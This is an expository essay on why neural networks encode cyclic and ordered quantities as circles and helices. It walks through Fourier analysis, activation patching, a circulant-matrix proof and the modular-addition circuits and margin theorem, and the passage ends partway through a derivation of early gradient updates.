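# Why neural networks represent numbers, positions and cyclic concepts as circles and helices

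## The shapes, how they are found, and what it would mean for them to be chosen

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers and calculates with it. When the inputs have a natural order, the lists often form a regular pattern. In many language models, the twelve months lie around a circle in calendar order. Integers lie on helices, and positions in a line of text lie on a twisting curve. Small networks trained on modular addition (adding on a clock face) also put their numbers on circles. These shapes emerge during training, without anyone programming them in, in networks of very different sizes and designs.

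Researchers disagree about why networks use circles and helices. Some think training favours these shapes because they simplify the network's later calculations. Others attribute them to the order in which networks learn things, limited room inside the network, or regularities in the training text. Comparing these views requires some vocabulary, a short proof, and a clear definition of what it would mean for training to have "chosen" a shape.

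### Representations and the parts that use them

A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of numbers it computes for that input there. A vector with a thousand entries is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, so the representations of several inputs can form a shape. For example, the twelve months give twelve points, which may or may not form a ring.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a stored vector called its embedding. At each position in the text, a running vector called the residual stream starts from the token's embedding and passes through the layers. Each layer adds to this vector through two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at the current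 position by one matrix and the vectors at earlier positions by another, then takes the inner product of each resulting pair as a score. It uses these scores to add a weighted average of information from the earlier positions, with higher scores getting more weight. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result (a "neuron"), and multiplies by another matrix.

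A matrix can rotate, stretch or flatten a set of points, but it cannot bend them. An inner product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them. So the arrangement of the points limits what the next component can do with them in one step.

### Finding a shape, and finding out whether the network uses it

Nobody can visualize a thousand dimensions, so researchers usually start with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model that has to track how many characters have appeared since the last line break to predict the next break. They averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. Six components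 held 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, and the counts traced something like a helix in the first three. Even fewer components can capture most of the variation in networks trained on modular addition. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that in three of the designs it studied, two components explain more than 99% of the variance within a group of neurons.

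A discrete Fourier transform looks for repetition. Take the vectors e(0), e(1), …, e(N−1) for the first N numbers and compute

F(T) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πi·n/T).

If part of the vector repeats every T numbers, the terms reinforce one another and F(T) is large. Otherwise they mostly cancel. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined.

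A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a quantity, such as a number's last digit, off the representation. Fu and colleagues proved that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read off remainders. Their counterexample writes each number as a remainder r plus m full blocks of T (with T = 10, the number 37 has r = 7 and m = 3) and gives it the one-dimensional embedding A·r + B·m. The spike at period T depends only on A, so increasing B doesn't change it. But when B is large, numbers with different remainders are interleaved, so a linear probe cannot separate them.

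A good probe score can also mislead. A linear probe recovers Haiku's character count with an R² of 0.985, although the counts do not lie on a line. The score shows that the quantity is recoverable, but not what shape its representation has or whether the network uses it.

Testing whether a model uses a shape requires intervening on its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard procedure. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark that the model uses. To test a shape, researchers overwrite only the few coordinates in which it lies. Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt with 42 characters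 on its current line and swapped in the average vector for other counts, within the six-dimensional subspace alone. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

Putting a healthy activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into a healthy run tests whether the healthy one is necessary. If two components do the same job, breaking only one changes nothing, and a careless experimenter concludes that neither matters. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies a related limitation. In one idealised class of interactions, patching a single site at a time cannot detect 30.0% of the possible dimensions of interaction when two sites are involved, and 71.4% when five are. A positive result is therefore easier to interpret than a negative one.

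### Twelve months on a circle

Put month number m at an angle of 30·m degrees, so that January sits at 30°, June at 180° and December at 360°. "Five months later" is then a turn of 150°. January goes to 180°, which is June. November goes from 330° to 480°, which is the same as 120°, which is April. In coordinates, with θ = 150°, the turn sends the point (x, y) to

(x·cos θ − y·sin θ, x·sin θ + y·cos θ).

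The four numbers in this formula do not depend on the starting month, so a single fixed matrix, of the kind a layer already has, computes "five months later" for any month.

Suppose months were instead stored as the numbers 1 to 12 along a line. To move five months ahead, the network could add 5 from January to July, but from August on it would have to subtract 7, so it would need some way to tell the two cases apart.

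Ordinary numbers do not wrap round, and a circle of period 10 would put 7, 17 and 27 on the same point. A helix fixes this with a third coordinate that grows steadily:

n → (cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), c·n).

Adding three now rotates the point by 108° and moves it a fixed distance along the axis, again the same from every starting point. A helix in a language model may combine several circles of different periods with one such line, and it need not look much like a spring. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) defines its candidate shapes by coordinates like those above and then allows any linear map of them, which can stretch or flatten the curve.

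### Why shift symmetry produces sine waves

Circles turn up so readily because of a fact from linear algebra. Suppose n items sit around a cycle, numbered 0 to n−1, and some table G relates every pair. It might hold their similarities, or how often they occur together. The table has shift symmetry if the entry for items i and j depends only on the number of steps between them: G(i, j) = g(j − i), counted around the cycle, with g(d) = g(−d) because distance is the same in both directions. (Mathematicians call such a table a symmetric circulant matrix.)

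An eigenvector of G is a vector that G only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The claim is that sampled cosine and sine waves are eigenvectors of G for any g.

Take a wave that completes k full turns around the cycle, cos(ωj) with ω = 2πk/n, and multiply it by G. Entry i of the result is

Σ g(j − i)·cos(ωj), summed over all j.

Write j = i + d. Both g and the wave repeat after n steps, so d can run once around the cycle no matter which i we started from, and the entry becomes Σ g(d)·cos(ωi + ωd). The angle-addition formula splits this into

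cos(ωi)·Σ g(d)·cos(ωd) − sin(ωi)·Σ g(d)·sin(ωd).

In the second sum the terms for d and −d cancel, since g is equal for both and the sine changes sign. What remains is cos(ωi) times a number that does not involve i:

λ(k) = Σ g(d)·cos(2πkd/n).

So the cosine wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ(k). The same steps with sin(ωj) give the same λ(k). Each k therefore gives a pair of eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue, except for k = 0 and, when n is even, k = n/2. In those cases the sine is zero at every item, which leaves only the cosine. Together these are n mutually perpendicular vectors, so they form a complete set of eigenvectors.

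The Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of representations, determines their arrangement up to rotation. Multiplying each of its unit-length eigenvectors by √λ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue, gives one coordinate for every item. If a cosine and a sine are eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues, they give item j the coordinates √(2λ/n)·(cos ωj, sin ωj), where n is the number of items, so the items lie on a circle.

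For example, take four items and let the first row of G be (2, 1, 0, 1). Each later row is the previous one shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front, which gives (1, 2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 2). Each item then has inner product 2 with itself, 1 with each of its two neighbours and 0 with the item opposite.

| Wave | Values at items 0, 1, 2, 3 | Eigenvalue |
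|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4 |
| Cosine, one turn (k = 1) | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 2 + 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 |
| Sine, one turn (k = 1) | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 2 |
| Alternating (k = 2) | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

After scaling, the constant wave gives every item the coordinate 1, and the equal pair puts the items at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), a quarter-turn apart on a circle of radius 1. The alternating wave contributes nothing. Items 0 and 1 have inner product 1·1 + 1·0 + 0·1 = 1, and items 0 and 2 have 1·1 − 1·1 = 0, which match the table. PCA subtracts the average first, which removes the constant coordinate and leaves the circle.

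With twelve months there are several such pairs, which complete one cycle a year, two cycles a year and so on. Which pair has the largest eigenvalues depends on g. If similarity fades smoothly with distance, it is usually the slowest pair, and a plot of the top two components then shows a plain ring.

The proof fails for an open line, such as the years of the twentieth century, because it relies on d running once around the cycle. An item near one end has neighbours mostly on one side, so the range of d depends on i and the sine terms no longer cancel. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out the case where the table's entries decay exponentially with distance. In the limit of many closely spaced items, the components are still sines and cosines, but they no longer come in equal pairs or complete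 a whole number of turns, so the items form an open, rippled curve.

### Four accounts with the same mathematics

The trouble is that every serious explanation of these shapes can lean on this lemma.

According to the computation account, training selects a shape because the operations that use it then need little computation. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) study addition on a cycle of p numbers. To add a and b, a network can score each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The score depends only on how far c is from the right answer, so the table of scores has shift symmetry.

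According to the learning account, a shape appears because gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, amplifies that shape's components first, whether or not the shape is the most efficient. For modular addition, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, found that the leading terms of the early weight updates involve matrices that shift every item by a fixed number of places. These matrices all have the Fourier waves as eigenvectors.

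According to the packing account, a shape results when a network keeps many values distinguishable in few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues start with an ideal table of similarities between positions, in which nearby positions are similar and distant ones are unrelated, and keep only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

On the statistics account, a shape comes from regularities in the training text. Karkada and colleagues apply the lemma to a table of how often pairs of months appear near each other.

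All four matrices have the same shift symmetry, so they all produce the same waves. A circle is therefore good evidence that there was a shift symmetry somewhere but poor evidence about where, and it cannot by itself show which account is right. The eigenvalues are more informative because they determine which waves are strong, and the accounts may differ on that. *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) similarly concludes that when several solutions serve the training objective equally well, neither the presence nor the absence of geometric structure is enough to diagnose how a network encodes relations.

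### Cheap in what sense?

The computation account needs a currency, and its defenders do not all use the same one.

The most exact version concerns the size of the weights. A network's margin on an example is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong answer, and its margin on a dataset is the smallest of these. In the networks of Morwani and colleagues, doubling every weight multiplies every score by eight, which raises a positive margin without improving the network's answers. So they use the normalised margin, which is the margin after rescaling the weights to a total size of one. A solution does well by this measure if it reaches a given margin with small weights. There is reason to expect training to favour such solutions, because with a very small penalty on large weights, the weights that best satisfy the training objective approach the largest possible normalised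 margin.

"Cheap" can also mean that the solution needs few neurons or layers, that a single linear map can read off the answer, or that the shape occupies few dimensions and leaves the rest free for other information. It can also mean that the solution needs less training data. A rule needs less than a memorised table, because the table has no entries for pairs missing from the training data.

Whether a circle is efficient depends on which resource is measured, because a representation that uses less of one can use more of another. In principle, any single frequency is enough to pick out the correct sum on a cycle, but Morwani and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide network the solution with the largest margin uses every frequency. That solution keeps the weights smaller but uses more neurons. A straight line represents 150 character counts in the fewest dimensions, but adjacent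 counts then sit very close together unless the largest are represented by enormous vectors.

### What would show that training chose a shape

Gradient descent has no preferences, so "chosen" has to be defined without them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a suggestion from the philosophy of biology that a state acquires a function through a history of selection for its effects, and that training is such a history. Applied here, a shape is chosen if the network has it because of what it does for the network's calculations. This implies that training would not have produced the shape if it had not helped with those calculations, a claim with testable consequences.

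First, the network must use the shape, which researchers test by patching. This requirement is stricter than it looks because related quantities share directions. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the last digit of the answer and the carry, so a probe for the last digit may be detecting the product instead. Kumar and colleagues studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models, testing whether a concept was decodable, whether it had a definite shape, whether the shape was the concept's own and whether the output depended on it. Of 1,330 combinations of model, layer, concept and settings, 46 passed all four tests, a figure they consider conservative. Use alone does not show that the shape was chosen, because a network can use a shape it acquired for some other reason.

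A chosen shape should also change when the computation changes and the data do not. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) gives an example from vision, in which the images and the network were held fixed but the network had to predict something different. Its sensitivity reorganised around the newly relevant factor. A more closely related case, which I find more instructive, would make it hard to give a single verdict on whether each shape is chosen.

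Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a small attention network to report the largest number it had seen so far. Its embeddings formed a curve stretched along one direction, and the network compared numbers along that direction. When they replaced inner-product attention with attention based on distance, the dominant direction disappeared. The curvature in the other dimensions persisted, even with a readout that could in principle have told the numbers apart without it. On this evidence, only the stretch looks chosen.

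Conversely, the shape should be absent from models that do not perform the computation. But Karkada and colleagues found the month circle in simple word-embedding models, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other and never calculate a date. Month arithmetic may still explain why a larger model keeps or sharpens the circle, but it is not needed to explain why the circle appears.

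Finally, the shape should do better on the quantity being optimized than alternatives that also perform the task. Morwani and colleagues make this comparison for modular addition. They construct a network that gets every sum right without concentrating its weights on particular frequencies, and its margin is lower. Hindupur and colleagues show how the comparison can go wrong when an alternative does only part of the task. If their network only had to compare numbers, the embeddings with the smallest total size would lie on a single ray from the origin. But the network must also output the largest number, and its readout would give the same output for every point on the ray.

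Also, unless training penalises large weights, the fact that a shape needs smaller ones doesn't explain why a network learns it. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on modular addition with 10% of the training labels replaced at random. Without weight decay, the penalty on large weights, the network fitted every training example, including those with wrong labels, but got none of the unseen sums right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it got almost all of the unseen sums right.

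## The computation account: circles as the lowest-cost way to add on a cycle

The best evidence for the computation account comes from modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Researchers know in unusual detail how small networks do this, and for one kind of network they can prove which solution needs the smallest weights.

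### The circuit for addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The model took a, b and an equals sign as input, and had 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it got nearly all the others right. The researchers worked out from its weights how it did the addition.

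The embedding places each number on several circles at once. For a frequency k, it contains the coordinates

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113,

so going from a to a + 1 turns the point through k/113 of a full circle. Six frequencies had appreciable strength in the embeddings, and the later layers made real use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The attention heads and the MLP then multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b and combine the products:

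cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

This gives a point at the angle of the sum, and the wrapping takes care of itself, as it did with the months.

Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc).

For a given output, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so they can be stored in the output weights. A single matrix then does the whole step and also adds up the scores from the five frequencies. All five cosines equal 1 at the correct answer, and they partly cancel at other answers.

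Nanda and colleagues tested this description against the network. If it is correct, the map from MLP neurons to scores should consist of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The part of the map outside those directions was less than 0.55% of the map's size. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of waves at one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activation.

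Deletion experiments give stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss (the error measure used in training) considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise left over from memorising the training pairs. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's output instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers, so this network meets the requirement that it actually use the shape.

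### Why one circle is not enough

When p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, so the correct answer is 8 mod 7 = 1. The scores cos(2πk(8 − c)/7) are as follows.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
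| Sum | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Every row has its maximum at the correct answer, so a single frequency is enough to rank that answer first, but only by a margin of 1 − 0.62, or about 0.38. The closest wrong answers differ between rows. They are 0 and 2 for k = 1, 4 and 5 for k = 2, and 3 and 6 for k = 3. Adding the rows gives every wrong answer a total of −0.5, which is 3.5 below the correct answer's total.

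A single circle gives a much smaller margin on a larger cycle, because neighbouring points are closer together. For p = 113, the margin from one frequency is 1 − cos(2π/113), about 0.0015, whichever frequency the network uses. The five frequencies from Nanda and colleagues' network, equally weighted, give a margin of about 2.4.

A few frequencies go a long way even if nobody selects them carefully. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that if a network draws m frequencies at random for a cycle of n numbers, the margin exceeds δ·m with probability at least ρ whenever

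m > (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, a cycle of length 113 needs four frequencies, and a cycle of length one million needs only twelve. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and MLPs with many moduli and found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of the modulus n.

They compare the method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a number's remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the two sets have only one candidate in common. A circle is less exact because it gives high scores to all the candidates near the right answer on that circle, but the overlap between circles still identifies the answer.

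### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also add with circles without multiplying coordinates. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention held constant, so that it could only average the two embeddings. Both kinds learned circles. The researchers call the multiplication method the "clock", and they found that the constant-attention network used a different one, the "pizza".

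The pizza starts from the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite if the factor in front is negative. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, because opposite directions double to the same one. ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, can do this approximately, since two of them make an absolute value and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

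|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor weakens the pizza algorithm for some pairs of inputs. If a and b are almost opposite on the circle, their midpoint is near the centre and every score shrinks towards zero. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the factor is 0.62 at k = 1, 0.22 at k = 2 and 0.90 at k = 3. Different pairs are weak on different circles, which is another reason several circles help a pizza network. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get every sum right.

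The method a network learned depended on its architecture. The clock method requires multiplication, which attention can do, while the pizza method can use absolute values instead. As Zhong and colleagues varied attention from constant to fully adjustable, networks switched from pizza to clock. Wider networks, whose linear layers can do more, switched at a higher attention setting. This is encouraging for the computation account, because networks used the method that their architecture made easier. But both methods use a circle, so we can't tell from the circle alone which calculation the network does next.

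*On the geometry and topology of representations* casts doubt on whether the clock and the pizza are really two algorithms. It examines the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency, for every pair (a, b) modulo 59. In theory, these points form a filled disc, as pizza midpoints do, if the neurons respond to a and b with the same phase, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if the phases are independent. Networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention both produced the disc, including the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example. A torus appeared only in MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side. The paper concludes that a pure clock, in which attention puts each pair straight onto a circle at the angle of its sum, does not arise in practice.

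The networks still differ, even though they share a disc. Zhong and colleagues had measured how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two embeddings, and found a similarity of 99% in their pizza example and 33% in their clock example. The dispute is mostly about where in the network the multiplication happens. In both accounts, the numbers start on circles and the scores end up close to cosines of a + b − c.

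A bigger difficulty for the account is that clean circles are less universal than the famous examples suggest. Many accurate networks failed Zhong and colleagues' test for circles, which required each of the first four principal components of the embeddings to match a single wave almost perfectly. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers passed, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some that failed had embeddings along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. But the test is strict, and PCA can mix two circles of similar size into components that match neither, so a network that fails may still have Fourier features.

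### The solution with the smallest weights

Morwani and colleagues asked which solution has the largest normalised margin, and their answer is a theorem. It concerns a network with one hidden layer, no biases and squared activations. The inputs are one-hot, meaning that each number has its own input line and there is no separate embedding. A neuron with input weights u and v and output weights w adds

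(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

to the score of candidate c. The researchers measure total weight size with what they call the L2,3 norm: take the ordinary length of each neuron's weight vector, cube it, add up the cubes and take the cube root.

For a prime p > 2 and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest possible margin over all p² pairs is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

In every network that reaches it, each active neuron's three sets of weights, u, v and w, are cosines of one frequency. Within that neuron, the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w. Across the network, every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

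The proof begins with one neuron and its average margin over all pairs and wrong answers. Expanding the square gives u(a)² + 2u(a)v(b) + v(b)². The squared terms each involve only one of the inputs, so on average they favour no answer over another, and only the product helps. In terms of Fourier components, the neuron's average margin is proportional to

Σ û(j)·v̂(j)·ŵ(−j), summed over all frequencies j other than 0,

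where û(j) gives the strength and phase of frequency j in u. Each term multiplies three strengths together, but the limit on weight size applies to their squares, and this favours concentration. Suppose a neuron splits its weights evenly between two frequencies. Each strength falls to 1/√2 of what it was, and each triple product to about 0.35. Two of those add up to 0.71, so the split costs the neuron 29% of its average margin.

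A network's worst-case margin can't exceed its average margin. So if a network has the best possible average, and its score for the correct answer exceeds every wrong answer's score by the same amount on every input pair, no other network can have a larger margin. Morwani and colleagues construct such a network. The formula for cos(w(a + b − c)) contains four triple products, and two neurons can compute each of them, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. The network therefore needs eight neurons per frequency, or 4(p − 1) in total. Summing over all the frequencies gives every wrong answer the same score, as the bottom row of the table shows for p = 7.

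A network with the largest margin must also use every frequency. It must give all the wrong answers the same score, so its scores form a single spike at the right answer. Because a spike contains every frequency and each neuron can supply only one, the network needs at least one neuron for each frequency.

Trained networks of this kind behave as predicted. In a network with 500 neurons and p = 71, trained with a small penalty on the L2,3 norm, gradient descent brought the margin close to the theoretical maximum and spread the neurons almost evenly over the frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that two-layer networks trained on every pair also have one frequency per neuron and nearly equal numbers of neurons at each frequency.

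### A lookup table that also works

The theorem is informative because a network can add correctly without using waves. Morwani and colleagues built a counterexample with two neurons for each pair of inputs. The two neurons use the same 4xy trick to add 1 to the correct answer's score when given that pair, and they add nothing when given any other pair. The network is therefore a lookup table, and its weights have equal strength at every frequency.

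The table also needs far more neurons. For p = 113 it has 25,538, compared with 448 in the Fourier construction. Its normalised margin is smaller too, at about 0.385/p² even when the weights within each neuron are balanced as favourably as possible. The Fourier margin is 2.2 times as large for p = 7 and 7.6 times as large for p = 113, and the ratio grows roughly as √(p/2). Each neuron in the table is useful for only one pair of inputs, whereas the weights of a Fourier neuron help with sums all round the cycle.

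### Beyond cycles

Adding on a cycle is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. For groups like these, matrices are used in place of waves. Each operation has a matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a "representation", in a different sense from the one used so far. Every finite group has a basic collection of representations, and for a cycle these are the rotations that produce circles.

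Morwani and colleagues proved a version of their theorem for groups whose irreducible representations, the basic sets of matrices that describe a group, have only real entries. If there are enough neurons and the traces of the matrices meet a certain condition, each neuron in a maximum-margin network uses a single irreducible representation, and the network uses all of them except the trivial one. The condition holds for the groups of rearrangements of up to five objects. When it fails, each neuron still uses just one, but the network may leave some out. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the analysis to sums of more than two numbers on a cycle.

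The group theorem explains a pattern that *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reported in trained networks. But knowing what the weights are made of is not enough to tell what the network calculates with them. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later reverse-engineered networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and concluded that the networks sort the inputs into subsets, without multiplying matrices.

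### How far the theorem reaches

Real networks rarely square their activations, but pure cosines also work with ReLU. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with cosine weights and matching phases gets any given sum right with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. Cosines may not be the best choice for ReLU, though. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 97 and found input weights close to square waves, which jump between a high value and a low one.

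Swaroop then built networks by hand to compare the two waveforms. With 128 ReLU neurons, the network got 79.7% of sums right using square input waves and 74.8% using cosines. With squared activations, cosines did better, at 99.97% compared with 98.6% for square waves. At 512 neurons every version was nearly perfect. I think this supports the general idea behind the computation account, because training produces the waveform that works better with the network's activation function. But it counts against the idea that a perfect circle is always optimal. A square wave has about 81% of its power at its main frequency and the rest at multiples of it, while a cosine has 100% at its main frequency. In Morwani and colleagues' own ReLU network, the typical figure was between the two, at about 90%.

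The squared activation still seems to share the property of ReLU that matters. A ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and only |x| treats positive and negative inputs alike, as squaring does. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) trained networks with ReLU, then replaced the ReLU with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed perfect with |x|, x² or x⁴ and fell almost to zero with x or x³.

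The theorem's minimum width also matters. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a ReLU neuron trained alone does not always learn a single frequency, but one neuron is far below that minimum.

The theorem also assumes that the network trains on every pair, and it describes the best solution as the penalty on weights approaches zero. Nanda and colleagues used 30% of the pairs and a strong penalty. The theorem also doesn't show whether or how gradient descent reaches the best solution, which is the subject of the learning account.

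### Five frequencies or fifty-six

The most visible mismatch is the number of circles. For p = 113, the theorem predicts all 56 frequencies, but the transformer used five. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned every frequency, and that adding a second hidden layer or a trained embedding sharply reduced the number.

The choice of norm may explain much of this. Suppose that m frequencies share a network's weights equally, and that scores grow as the cube of the weights, as they do with squared activations. The L2,3 norm also adds up cubes, so each frequency can contribute 1/m of the full score, and the total stays the same however many frequencies share the weights. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares, so each frequency's weights shrink to 1/√m of full size and its score to 1/m^1.5, and the total score falls as m grows. For p = 113, the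 margins are as follows.

| Frequencies | Margin of the summed cosines | With cubes limited (÷ m) | With squares limited (÷ m^1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| All 56 | 56.5 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

Using every frequency is best when the limit is on cubes, as the theorem requires, but when the limit is on squares, the transformer's five frequencies do about 60% better than all 56.

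In a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with one-hot inputs, scores grow only as the square of the weights. The ordinary weight decay penalty grows at the same rate, so spreading the computation over many frequencies again doesn't increase the penalty. A trained embedding or an extra layer multiplies in another set of weights, which makes the growth cubic and should lead the network to use only a handful of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern. The calculation ignores attention, biases and any sharing of weights between frequencies, so it is only a plausible explanation. The learning procedure may also matter. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which studies how the choice of learning rule changes the solution, compared two networks on addition modulo 31. Both relied on a small set of frequencies, but one spread its reliance over more of them.

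Whether a ring is visible also depends on the number of circles. Morwani and colleagues' construction has a circle for every frequency, all the same size. The inner product between the input weights of two different numbers is then proportional to the sum of all the cosines, which is −1/2 for every pair. The 113 numbers are therefore all equally far apart in 112 dimensions, and PCA on the whole layer would find no ring. The circles become visible only when a researcher sorts the neurons by frequency. So the theorem explains why a single neuron's weights form a wave, but it doesn't fully explain why a network's embeddings form a few distinct circles, which also requires something to limit the number of frequencies.

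### Small weights and cheap computation

All of this measures efficiency by the size of the weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) explicitly calls a circuit efficient if it produces relatively large scores from relatively small parameters. But the computation account, as usually stated, is about the operations that come after the representation, not the size of the weights.

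The theorem minimizes the size of the weights across the whole calculation, including those that produce the representation. In the maximum-margin network, u, v and w have equal lengths, so two thirds of the squared weight is used to read in the two numbers and one third to score the answers. A shape that needs large weights to produce could therefore lose to one that needs slightly larger weights in the later steps.

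Keeping weights small can also mean using a larger network. For addition modulo 113 with squared activations, a single circle takes eight neurons and two dimensions, while the largest-margin construction takes 448 neurons and 112 dimensions. One-hot networks show that training favors small weights over fewer neurons and dimensions. Swaroop's networks for addition modulo 97 had 256 neurons whose main frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all 48 possibilities, although far fewer frequencies would have been enough to add correctly.

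## The learning account: Fourier features as what gradient descent grows first

The margin theorem identifies the most efficient solution to modular addition, but gradient descent might not find it, because it only makes small changes that reduce the current error. The learning account therefore starts with whether the first updates already favour sine waves, before the network can add.

### What the first updates contain

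Wang and colleagues worked this out for networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron has input weights u(a) and v(b) and output weights w(c), as in the margin theorem. The weights start small and random, so at first the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p.

Close to zero, a smooth activation function behaves like c₁h + (c₂/2)·h², where h = u(a) + v(b) is the neuron's input. If the first number is x, a training example (x, y) pushes u(x) in proportion to

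(c₁ + c₂·u(x) + c₂·v(y)) · (w(x + y) − w̄),

where w̄ is the average of the neuron's output weights. Now average over the second number. As y runs through all p values, x + y runs through all p answers, so w(x + y) − w̄ averages to zero. This removes the terms with c₁ and u(x), which don't depend on y, and leaves only the product of v and w. With weight decay λ, the weight changes at the rate

du(x)/dt = c · [(1/p)·Σ v(y)·w(x + y) − v̄·w̄] − λ·u(x), summed over all y.

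The training data enter only through the pairing of y with x + y. Wang and colleagues call this kind of statistic a probability signature: here, the probability of each combination of second number and answer, given the first number. For modular addition, the signature shifts every item by x places, so its eigenvectors are the Fourier waves. Writing the weights as sums of waves therefore turns the sum over y into a simple product. For each frequency r other than zero,

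dû(r)/dt = C·ŵ(r)·v̂(r)* − λ·û(r)

dv̂(r)/dt = C·ŵ(r)·û(r)* − λ·v̂(r)

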